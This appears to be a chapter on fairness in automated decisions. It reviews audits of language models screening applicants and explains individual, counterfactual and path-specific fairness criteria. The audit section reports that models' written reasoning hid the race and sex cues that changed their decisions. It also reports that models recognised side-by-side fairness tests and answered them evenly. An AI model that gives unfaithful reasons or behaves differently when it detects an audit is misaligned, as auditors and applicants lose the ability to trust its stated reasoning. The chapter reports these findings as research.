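Language models now screen job applicants. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software most of the largest American companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminate. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews early audits of language models, which mostly found gaps against minority applicants, though one found that hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names.

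In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) suspected that simple audits were missing bias. They gave models 111 information-technology résumés under names that signalled race and sex, and had them decide whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. These instructions worked in a bare prompt, where the four open-source models showed racial gaps in interview rates of no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest differences in interview rates reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White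 candidates and women over men.

Deleting the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, an obvious possible cause of the gaps, left them about as large as before. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering made the racial gap disappear, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. No one could have predicted this pattern from the bare prompt, which is a serious problem for any employer that relies on an audit run under simpler conditions than its own.

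The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or sex as a reason. They looked especially closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of the explanations acknowledged the applicant's demographics.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found the same thing on a larger scale, with exceptions. They had one language model propose attributes that might matter, then generated pairs of files that differed in one of them. They tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications, and looked for attributes that shifted decisions but appeared as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. The hiring effects were mostly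 3 to 5 percentage points. Across the three tasks, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 race or ethnicity effects favoured the minority group. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants with a minority religion, and religion appeared as a reason in 12.4% of the flipped cases. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, sometimes only to call demographics irrelevant, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the direction of an effect may partly reflect other features of the files, such as women's names appearing on résumés from particular occupations.

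Newer models seem to show smaller gaps, at least in simple settings. Gao and colleagues gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications with a real job posting and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. No later model significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected in training and then came closer to neutrality, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

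Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, with 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage. They presented twelve profiles in each field under 40 names and had the models rate them, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White applicants differed by about 0.2 points, within the margin of error, and the data rule out a difference above 0.084 points on the five-point rating scale. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank at least as much as any measured demographic effect, though the data do not show which is larger.

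These results are encouraging, but they do not overturn Karvonen and Marks's findings. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, without the company culture and the demand for the top 10% that produced the large gaps in 2025. The models also recognised some of the tests. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described 89% of these cases as fairness or bias tests. They never described applications shown singly that way, so recognition probably doesn't explain the small gaps there. Someone should repeat the 2025 experiment on current models with the realistic context restored.

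The results also depend on which output is tested. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that signalled different combinations of sex and ethnicity. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the male version, by 1.0% to 2.8%, the opposite direction from most of the interview audits. However, the versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The women's résumés used words like "understanding" and the men's used words like "technical". Keita and colleagues also tested versions with the same wording, in which only the names, honorifics and pronouns differed. The male estimate was still higher in some cases, and where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Whether the rest counts as bias depends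 on whether one regards the wording as part of the applicant's sex or part of the application.

Most of these figures are averages, which can hide a great deal of inconsistency. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two applications in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443, so the headline gap is only 510 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, for a gap of 3 points. Under a strict reading of the swap test, each of these pairs is a failure. Some of the flips probably have nothing to do with race, and the audit can't show how many because it never compared two names of the same race and sex, but an applicant can still lose an interview because of a name. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models.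 The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the names changed, but the evaluative language varied at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process this produced changes in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

### When the proxy remains

A model that treats every name alike can still infer race from other details in a résumé. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. With Meta's company details in the prompt, the open-source models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Colleges also signal prestige and other things, so this alone would not prove that the models inferred race. For better evidence, the researchers located a pattern of activity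 inside the models that distinguished Black from White people in a separate set of examples, then set it to a neutral value. This greatly reduced the college gap too, which suggests that the models were treating the college as a sign of race.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps in the other direction in mortgage lending. The study took 8,373 real applications from mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or heavily Asian neighbourhoods in five American states, and matched each neighbourhood with a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The two versions of each application had the same income, loan amount, debts and loan-to-value ratio, and differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population. The prompts didn't include names or state the applicant's race, so a name swap would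 have changed nothing.

Across 267,936 evaluations by four small open models under four different prompts, three of the models denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often. In the worst case, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with the real neighbourhood's data and 34.0% of the same applications with a White neighbourhood's data. The same model favoured Black names by 3 points in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a lender who had seen the hiring result would have expected the wrong kind of bias.

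Mistral-7B's denial rates barely changed, but the reasons it gave did. It gave applicants from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York an average of 3.5 reasons for denial, compared with 2.6 when the same applicants were given White neighbourhoods. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the file contained no credit history. Instructions did not reliably reduce the gap in denial rates. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

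The gaps may differ in size at real lenders. The models had no credit scores, which may have led them to rely on the neighbourhood data. The prompts stated the minority share as a number, a much clearer cue than a postcode, and did not use the format the models had learned to follow instructions in. The study does show that decisions can still depend heavily on race-related data after names and race are removed from a file.

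### Individual fairness

Both unawareness and the swap test concern one attribute at a time. Dwork and colleagues proposed a broader principle, that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. **Individual fairness** turns this into a condition on every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the probability of each possible decision for person x, so the rule may involve some randomness. The distance d(x, y), between 0 and 1, states how different the two people are for the purpose at hand. D measures how different their treatment is. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition: the treatment may not change faster than the people do. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all decisions a and halves the total:

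D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

When the only decisions are yes and no, this is simply the difference between the two chances of a yes.

Suppose the university defines the distance between two applicants as the difference between their test scores divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. Applicants with 64 and 65 points are then 0.05 apart. Under the existing threshold, the first is certain to be refused and the second certain to be admitted, so their chances of admission differ by 1, far more than the condition allows. Any sharp threshold violates the condition when applicants on either side of it have close scores. A lottery satisfies the condition if the chance of admission rises steadily from 0 at 55 points to 1 at 75. The applicants with 64 and 65 points then have chances of 45% and 50%.

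Many rules can satisfy the condition for a given distance d, and Dwork and colleagues let the organisation choose the one that best serves its purposes. For a finite set of people and decisions, linear programming can find that rule, although the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so a university that refused every applicant would be individually fair. But if d reflects the chance of graduating, the condition does stop the bad-faith university from filling its quota with likely dropouts, because it could not admit weak applicants from a group while refusing clearly similar ones from the same group.

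### Who sets the distance

This criterion depends on the distance d, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying it is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They want the distance to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Ideally it would capture the truth about who is similar, but they write that in practice it will probably be society's "current best approximation". They think that machine learning can help to measure distances within a group, but that comparisons across groups may need human judgement and knowledge of the field. One idea is to have a panel of experts judge selected pairs and to calculate the rest from those judgements.

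A biased distance does harm when it compares people across groups. In the university's causal model, something lowers the scores of the second group by 8 points, so an applicant with A = 1 and a score of 62 has the same background factors as one with A = 0 and a score of 70. Their raw scores put them 0.4 apart, and the lottery gives them chances of 35% and 75%, so the condition holds exactly. Over all applicants, the lottery admits about 66% of the first group and 34% of the second, almost the same as the old threshold did. Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that satisfying the condition guarantees approximate demographic parity only when the two groups as a whole are close together under d.

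If the university instead adds 8 points to the second group's scores before measuring distance, the two applicants become identical and must have equal chances of admission. The same lottery, run on the adjusted scores, admits 66% of each group. Dwork and colleagues mention that some admissions offices already make such adjustments. The formula does not determine which distance is right. People who think the 8 points reflect worse schooling will prefer the raw scores if they want the university to select the best-prepared students, and the adjusted scores if they want it to disregard differences in schooling.

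The best defence of the criterion is that organisations already rely on some notion of similarity, such as a credit score, and usually keep it private. Publishing the distance d gives outsiders something specific to dispute. This is an advantage if a regulator sets the distance or can reject it. If the organisation sets its own, it can make almost any decision rule satisfy the criterion by defining the people it treats differently as dissimilar.

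### A criterion of process or of outcome?

Individual fairness is hard to classify as either procedural or distributive. In one respect it is about outcomes, since it restricts only people's chances of getting a given decision, not which inputs the decision-maker uses or what reasons it gives. Suppose one lender decides from income and another from postcodes, but each applicant has the same chance of a loan from either. Then both lenders satisfy the condition or both violate it, even though most people would find their reasoning very different.

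In another respect, individual fairness is about process, because it constrains the rule that connects people to decisions. A table of admissions by group cannot show whether a rule satisfies it. It also governs chances rather than results, so two identical applicants may enter the university's lottery with equal odds and only one may get in. Someone who cares about the procedure will consider this a fair draw, even though someone who cares only about who gets a place will see unequal treatment. Tang and colleagues distinguish comparative ideas of justice, which depend on what other people receive, from non-comparative ones, which depend only on what a person deserves. Individual fairness is clearly comparative. It is best understood as requiring the rule to be consistent, which is one part of a fair process.

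Kusner and colleagues point out that the distance d can also come from a causal model. If d compares people by background factors that their group did not affect, treating similar people alike means giving the applicant with 62 points the same decision they would have received in the other group.

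## Counterfactual fairness: would the decision have been the same for this person?

**Counterfactual fairness** requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution in the actual world and in one where their protected attribute had been different. Kusner and colleagues state it as a condition on every set of inputs x and attribute value a that a person might have:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

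This must hold for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′, with the same background factors U and everything that A affects recomputed. Given all we know about this person, each prediction must be exactly as likely as it would have been had they belonged to another group. The evidence to the right of the bar is the same on both sides, so the formula compares a person with themselves rather than with someone from the other group who has the same file.

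The university's threshold of 65 fails the condition. For the refused applicant with A = 1, 62 points and a background factor of 10, the chance of admission is 0 on the left side of the formula and 1 on the right, where the score becomes 70. A swap test doesn't detect this because it leaves the score at 62. The decision would also change for everyone else whose background factor lies between 5 and 13, a range that covers a third of each group. The 50 people in this range in the second group are refused but would have been admitted if they had belonged to the first group, while the 50 in the first group are admitted but would have been refused if they had belonged to the second.

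The university could meet the condition by calculating U = T − 60 + 8A for each applicant and admitting everyone with a U of at least 9. It would still admit 150 people, but the pass mark would be 69 for the first group and 61 for the second. The applicant with 62 points would get in, and would also have got in with 70 points as a member of the first group. This rule fails the swap test, and an applicant from the first group with 68 points could complain of losing out to someone with 62. Whether that complaint is justified depends on whether the university should disregard the 8-point difference, and the formula assumes that it should.

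### Why a zero average effect is not enough

A weaker condition would require only that A have no effect on average:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1))

Suppose half of a college's applicants want to study engineering and half want to study nursing, and that sex has no influence on the choice. A prejudiced committee admits only the men who chose engineering and the women who chose nursing. It would admit half the applicants if all were men and half if all were women, so the average effect of sex is zero. The effects cancel because being a man helps everyone who chose engineering and hurts everyone who chose nursing. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had been of the other sex.

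Kusner and colleagues argue that the objection that effects rarely cancel like this in practice is also a counterfactual claim, and that it is better to make such claims openly.

### What a fair predictor may use

The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only variables that A does not cause, directly or through other variables. To prove that this works, let W be such a variable. The abduction step uses the same evidence in both worlds, so U has the same distribution in both. The action step changes only the equation for A. The prediction step computes W from its own equation and those of its causes, and none of these involves A, since otherwise A would be a cause of W. For any given U, W therefore takes the same value in both worlds, and so does any prediction computed only from such variables.

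Background factors qualify because no observed variable causes them. A predictor can also be counterfactually fair while using variables that A affects, if the effects cancel, as they do in the insurance formula that uses both car colour and group. Such cancellation is unusual, so in practice people who build these predictors follow the simpler rule of using only variables that A does not affect.

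Under this rule, a lender that protects only the applicant's race could still use the mother's race, because the mother's race affects the applicant's and not the reverse. Kusner and colleagues attribute this problem to an incomplete list of protected attributes, which they say should include any causes of those attributes. The criterion also does not require accuracy, so a university that rejects every applicant satisfies it.

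### The learning algorithm

Accuracy enters when somebody trains a predictor under the constraint. The algorithm that Kusner and colleagues propose, FairLearning, needs a causal model and a set of records with A, X and Y. It then works as follows:

1. For each person in the records, infer the background factors from x and a. If the evidence only narrows U down, draw m samples from the possible values. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for sampling from distributions that are hard to calculate, can do this.
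2. Replace each person's record with m copies, each containing one of the sampled values of U.
3. Fit a predictor of Y to the enlarged data, using as inputs only U and the observed variables that A does not affect.
4. For a new person, infer U in the same way and average the predictions over its possible values.

For the university, one copy per applicant is enough, because the score and the group determine U exactly. Step 3 would estimate how the chance of graduating rises with U. The protected attribute and the variables it affects are used only to infer U, but they are necessary for that. Without knowing an applicant's group, the university could not tell whether a score of 62 meant a U of 2 or of 10.

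Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption about the causal model. At Level 1, the predictor uses only observed variables that A does not affect. The modeller needs to know only which variables these are, but for attributes such as race and sex there may be few or none. At Level 2, the modeller posits unobserved causes, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed variables without fully determining them. At Level 3, the model is deterministic, usually with additive errors. Each variable then equals a function of its observed causes plus an error term, and the predictor uses the error terms as inputs. The university's equation T = 60 − 8A + U is a Level 3 model. Each higher level lets the predictor extract more information from the file but requires assumptions that are harder to defend.

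### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from the entrance exam (LSAT) and the earlier grade-point average (GPA), with race and sex as protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affect both scores, so they had no features to use at Level 1.

Their Level 2 model has one unobserved cause, knowledge, which affects the LSAT, the GPA and first-year grades. Race and sex also affect all three directly. The model assumes that knowledge is independent of race and sex, so any difference in average scores between groups counts as an effect of race or sex. The researchers estimated each student's knowledge from their scores, race and sex, and predicted first-year grades from that estimate alone.

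The Level 3 model has no variable for knowledge. The researchers predicted each student's LSAT score and GPA from race and sex, then subtracted the predictions from the actual values. The differences show how far a student is above or below others of the same race and sex, and the researchers used them to predict first-year grades.

Root mean squared error measures the typical size of a prediction's mistake, with large mistakes weighing more. On the fifth of the data set aside for testing, it came to:

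| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Remainders of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |

Kusner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, but it looks larger when compared with a baseline that predicts the same grade for every student, which they did not report. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports this baseline for 20,412 of the students, with only race treated as protected. The baseline had an error of 0.952, the full model 0.896, and two counterfactually fair predictors 0.932 and 0.929. The full model improved on the baseline by only 0.056, and the fair predictors kept roughly 36% to 41% of that improvement.

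The survey cannot show what grades a student would have earned as a member of another race, so Kusner and colleagues tested fairness on simulated data. They assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey, and generated students with their actual race and sex, then again with different ones. They then compared the full and unaware predictors' predicted grades for the two versions. The full predictor's grades shifted with race but hardly with sex, which has little effect on scores in the fitted model. The unaware predictor's grades shifted in a similar pattern, but by less.

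If the Level 2 model is right, this shows that the two ordinary predictors are unfair. Kusner and colleagues defend the method as normal practice in causal inference research, and it is, because real data never contain the true counterfactuals. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) also validates its method on fully or partly synthetic data, where researchers can compute them. But researchers have since trusted the Level 2 model more than its evidence supports. Ma and colleagues treat it as the true causal model of the law-school data and grade every method against it.

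### When the label is biased

The criterion has a clearer advantage when the recorded outcome is unreliable. In the example of the city that predicts arrests from where people live, Kusner and colleagues point out that Y = 0 in the arrest records means only that the police have not caught someone committing a crime, not that the person has never committed one.

Suppose two racial groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 offenders. The first group lives where the police catch 20% of offenders, and the second where they catch 60%. A predictor that correctly predicts every arrest flags 20 people in the first group and 60 in the second. It satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity because both criteria measure errors against arrest records. If heavier patrols only add arrests, 40 of the 60 would not have been arrested had they belonged to the first group and lived in its neighbourhood. The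 predictor is counterfactually unfair to those 40 people. A counterfactually fair predictor would have to predict from background factors that race does not affect.

The criterion treats real outcomes the same way if the protected attribute A causes them. Kusner and colleagues imagine a borrower who is qualified for a job but loses it because of an employer's prejudice, and then defaults on a loan. The default is real and correctly recorded. Had the borrower belonged to another group, they would have had the job and might have repaid. The bank must make the same decision in both cases, so it cannot use even a perfect forecast of default. Someone who thinks a lender should answer only for its own prejudice will find this too demanding.

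The same reasoning applies to the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity, which arises when base rates differ between groups. Kusner and colleagues would replace Y with the nearest quantity that A does not affect. This quantity has the same distribution in every group, and they conclude that the conflict becomes irrelevant. The conflict does disappear for the new target, but an auditor who checks the predictions against actual defaults will still find it.

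Changing the target also removes only the bias that the causal model attributes to A. If the police watch renters more closely than homeowners, and the causal model treats renting as unrelated to race, the predictor may still use renting as an input. The algorithm would even favour this input, because it helps to predict arrests.

Counterfactual estimates can depend heavily on where the causal model begins. Kusner and colleagues used New York police records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014 and assumed that race and one unobserved factor, independent of race, led to frisks, searches, force and arrests. The police made 5,659 arrests, but under the model they would have made 3,722 if every man had been White and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. Kusner and colleagues do not claim that the model has a solid theoretical basis. It also covers only men whom the police had already stopped,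 so it leaves out any effect of race on who gets stopped.

### Switch rates

Auditors now usually measure counterfactual fairness by counting how often decisions change between the actual and counterfactual versions of people. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, use two such rates:

Positive switch rate = people who go from Ŷ = 0 to Ŷ = 1 / people with Ŷ = 0

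Negative switch rate = people who go from Ŷ = 1 to Ŷ = 0 / people with Ŷ = 1

At the university, moving the second group into the first would turn 50 of its 100 refusals into admissions, a positive switch rate of 50%. Moving the first group into the second would turn 50 of its 100 admissions into refusals, a negative switch rate of 50%. Both rates are zero for any counterfactually fair rule that involves no randomness.

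Some audits combine both directions in the flip rate, the share of all decisions that change. In *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) computed it for three classifiers on about five million simulated bank transactions. When they changed the sending country to the United States and adjusted the account's expected activity to match, between 0.14% and 0.21% of decisions flipped. For comparison, only about 0.1% of the transactions were suspicious. Multerer and colleagues note that the flip rate doesn't show whether a country's customers gain or lose.

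Readers of such figures should check whether the auditor computed true counterfactuals or only swapped the protected attribute. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) acknowledges that its test "captures influence within the model and not real world causation". *CAFP* (2026) corrects a classifier by averaging its outputs for both values of the protected attribute, without a causal model. This would change nothing at the university, because the threshold rule rejects a score of 62 whichever group is listed in the file.

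Switch rates also work for decisions made in sequence. In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a programme for 207 patients at risk of misusing opioids. Each week for twelve weeks, software chose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counsellor. To estimate a patient's counterfactual pain score, the method finds the patient's rank within their own group and looks up the score at that rank in the other group, taking earlier scores and calls into account. It assumes that a single unobserved factor affects each score and that more of it always means a higher score.

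With ethnicity as the protected attribute, a policy that used all the data chose a different call for the patient's counterfactual version 46% of the time. Leaving ethnicity out reduced this to 17%, and Zhang and colleagues' method reduced it to 10%. For sex, leaving the attribute out gave a slightly lower rate than their method (6% against 9%), perhaps because errors in estimating the counterfactuals outweighed the small unfairness that remained. They computed these rates from counterfactuals estimated by their own procedure, so an error in the procedure would distort both the policy and its measured rate. Choosing calls at random gave a rate of 0%, and its estimated benefit to patients was within half a point of every other policy's, on totals of about 57. The data are therefore too noisy to show whether fairness reduced the benefit to these patients.

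### When nobody is sure of the graph

Every switch rate depends on an assumed causal graph, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. A wrong graph can cause harm that goes unnoticed. Ma and colleagues give the example of a world where race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects which car someone buys. An analyst who mistakenly thinks that the car affects salary will also think that race does not affect the car, and will use the car to predict salary. In a simulation, this mistake reduced the prediction error from 1.34 to 1.30, so choosing between the graphs by accuracy would have favored the wrong one, even though it increased the distance between predictions for different counterfactual groups from 3.07 to 3.79.

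Valério and colleagues respond by auditing a classifier under many graphs. The auditor first states what is certain, for example that nothing in the file can cause a person's race. An algorithm then searches for the graphs that best fit the data within these limits, and repeats the search on 100 random resamplings of the records. For each graph found, the auditor fits a set of equations, generates counterfactual versions of the people in the test data and computes the switch rates. The audit reports the average rate with an interval around it. It also reports the normalised entropy, which measures how much the graphs disagree. This is 0 when each possible arrow appears in all of the graphs or none of them, and 1 when each appears in half.

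They applied this to the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute, training three classifiers of their own to predict reoffending without race as an input. They assumed that none of the other variables affects race, age or sex, and that these three do not affect one another. Of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend, 28% to 39% would have received the opposite prediction had they been White. Of the White defendants predicted not to reoffend, 27% to 42% would have received the opposite prediction had they been Black. The intervals were narrow, and for one classifier both ends were identical to three decimal places.

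These intervals can look more precise than they are, because they leave out any doubt about the method's assumption of no hidden common causes and this audit's use of linear equations. The restrictions matter even more. In a simulation by Valério and colleagues, which used the same simple classifier and data throughout, the positive switch rate averaged 21% with no restrictions (interval 0% to 60%). It rose to 58% (50% to 67%) when they ruled out any cause of the protected attribute, and fell to 0.4% (0% to 7%) when they instead forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of the two inputs. An organisation could therefore get a favourable audit result with a narrow interval by persuading the auditor to forbid a particular arrow.

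Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, also reduces what the modeller needs to know, by grouping variables into clusters, such as medical results or physical test scores, and estimating only how the clusters affect one another. Several graphs may still fit the data, so the method identifies the clusters it might need to adjust for under each graph and trains the predictor against the worst case. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than earlier methods. But the method enforces interventional fairness, which compares whole populations under do(A = a) while holding certain accepted inputs fixed. The college committee that admits male engineers and female nurses would pass this test unless the auditor held the choice of subject fixed.

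### Correcting a finished model by optimal transport

Many organisations buy their models and cannot retrain them, so Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) correct the predictions of a finished model in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They assume that a student's coursework depends partly on an unobserved ability V, which is independent of the protected attribute and can be recovered from the student's file. They treat everything else that affects coursework, such as a distracting neighbour, as random noise that is drawn again in the counterfactual world. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness holds exactly when students of the same ability have the same distribution of predictions in every group.

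Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least cost. For single numbers such as grades, the cheapest way is to match ranks. The corrected prediction for a student of ability v is:

f₀ = w₀Q₀(r) + w₁Q₁(r)

Here r is the rank of the student's original prediction among members of their own group with the same ability v. Q₀(r) and Q₁(r) are the predictions at that rank and ability in each group, and w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Suppose a woman's predicted grade of 13 puts her at the 70th percentile of women of her ability, and a man at the 70th percentile of men of that ability has a predicted grade of 15. If the groups are equally large, both get a prediction of 14. Among fair predictors, this one is closest to the best unconstrained predictions.

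Few students have exactly the same ability, so in practice the method sorts them into bands. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of students available for the correction, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. They also prove that no other method can learn the best fair predictor at a faster rate. An organisation that will tolerate some unfairness can mix the original and corrected predictions. In theory, an equal mix leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full correction would add.

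On the law-school data, the correction removed about 99% of the original model's measured unfairness and raised its error by 5.4% when ability was estimated by the Level 2 method of 2017. Predicting from estimated ability alone also removed nearly all of the unfairness, but it raised the error by 8.6% because it discards everything else in the scores. When a neural network estimated ability instead, the correction raised the error by only 0.2% but left 20% of the unfairness. The measured fairness therefore depends heavily on the method used to estimate ability, which nobody can observe.

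Redrawing the noise also weakens the criterion's guarantee for an individual, because the counterfactual student has the same ability as the real student but may have different interests or luck. If the choice between engineering and nursing counts as noise, the prejudiced committee satisfies the criterion, because it admits half of the men and half of the women at every level of ability.

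## Which causal routes from group to decision are acceptable

Counterfactual fairness forbids the protected attribute from affecting the decision by any causal route. At Berkeley, women applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants, so sex affected admission through the choice of department. To satisfy the criterion, the university would have had to cancel that effect, for example by holding women to a lower standard than men in those departments. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) consider this requirement too strong because they see nothing unfair in an effect that runs through department choice.

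A ban on the total effect can also be too weak, because effects along different routes can cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, imagine a company where being a woman raises performance by one unit, which raises pay by one unit, and a biased executive adds one unit to men's pay. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so pay is counterfactually fair. Without the executive's bias, she would earn one unit more than she would have earned as a man.

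Both problems arise from combining the effects of all causal routes before judging them. **Path-specific fairness** applies to each route separately, so it allows the protected attribute to affect the decision along some routes but not others.

### Three routes to one score

Suppose a college ranks applicants by a decision score D, which depends on preparation M and a test score T:

M = 10 − 4A + U₁

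T = M − 3A + U₂

D = T − A

Membership of the second group (A = 1) lowers the decision score along three routes. On the direct route, A → D, the college deducts 1 point. The route through the test alone, A → T → D, lowers the score by 3 points, perhaps because the questions assume knowledge that is more common in the first group. The route through preparation, A → M → T → D, lowers it by 4 points, perhaps because of worse schools. The total effect is −8.

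Take an applicant with A = 1, U₁ = 2 and U₂ = 1. This person has M = 8, T = 6 and D = 5, and would have had a decision score of 13 in the first group. To block a route, the college sets A to 0 on the arrow where that route leaves A, keeps A = 1 on the other arrows, and recalculates:

| Routes blocked | M | T | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Direct | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Test alone | 8 | 9 | 8 |
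| Preparation | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Direct and test alone | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| All three | 12 | 13 | 13 |

The equations are linear, so everyone in the second group gains the same number of points from a given correction. A college that objects only to the preparation route adds 4 points. A college that accepts that route but objects to the other two also adds 4 points, so the two colleges admit the same people despite holding opposite views about which routes are fair.

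The direct route is the easiest to block. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (2020) notes that leaving A out of the prediction is enough. This approach, called fairness through unawareness, removes 1 of the 8 points in the example.

### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) labels variables instead of judging every route. A **resolving variable** is one that the protected attribute A influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as department choice at Berkeley. A decision shows **unresolved discrimination** if a causal path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If the college accepts preparation as resolving, the direct route and the route through the test alone are still unresolved. If it accepts the test score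 as resolving, only the direct route is unresolved. *CausalPre* (2025) similarly requires every causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome to contain at least one admissible variable.

Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" in a narrower sense than usual, for a variable that A affects and that we decide should not influence the prediction, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. A predictor R shows no **proxy discrimination** if intervening on the proxy P leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

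P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)), for all p and p′

Leaving the proxy P out of the inputs is enough if P affects no other input. If each unit of P raises another input X by β, the predictor has to subtract that contribution, for instance by using X − βP. The predictor therefore needs P as an input, just as the car insurer needed to know a driver's group. Any effect of A on X by other routes remains.

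The labels "resolving variable" and "proxy" come with opposite defaults. In what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint, every path from A to the decision is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, whereas in the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. The choice of default matters most for unexamined variables, which may be nearly all the variables in a large file.

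Both criteria apply to causal graphs and populations, not to what would have happened to a particular person. Kilbertus and colleagues chose this level deliberately, partly because one can change the name on a file but cannot intervene on a person's race. The criteria also label variables rather than whole routes. Calling the test score resolving therefore does not let the college accept the route through the test alone while rejecting the one through preparation, because both pass through the score. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this limitation because judging every path is "tedious in practice".

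### Limiting the average effect along a route

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, do judge individual routes, but on average over a population. A **path-specific effect** compares two averages. In one, A takes its active value along the chosen routes and its baseline value along the rest. In the other, it takes its baseline value everywhere. For the direct route and the route through the test alone, with a baseline of 0, the effect is:

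E[D(1, T(1, M(0)))] − E[D(0, T(0, M(0)))] = 6 − 10 = −4

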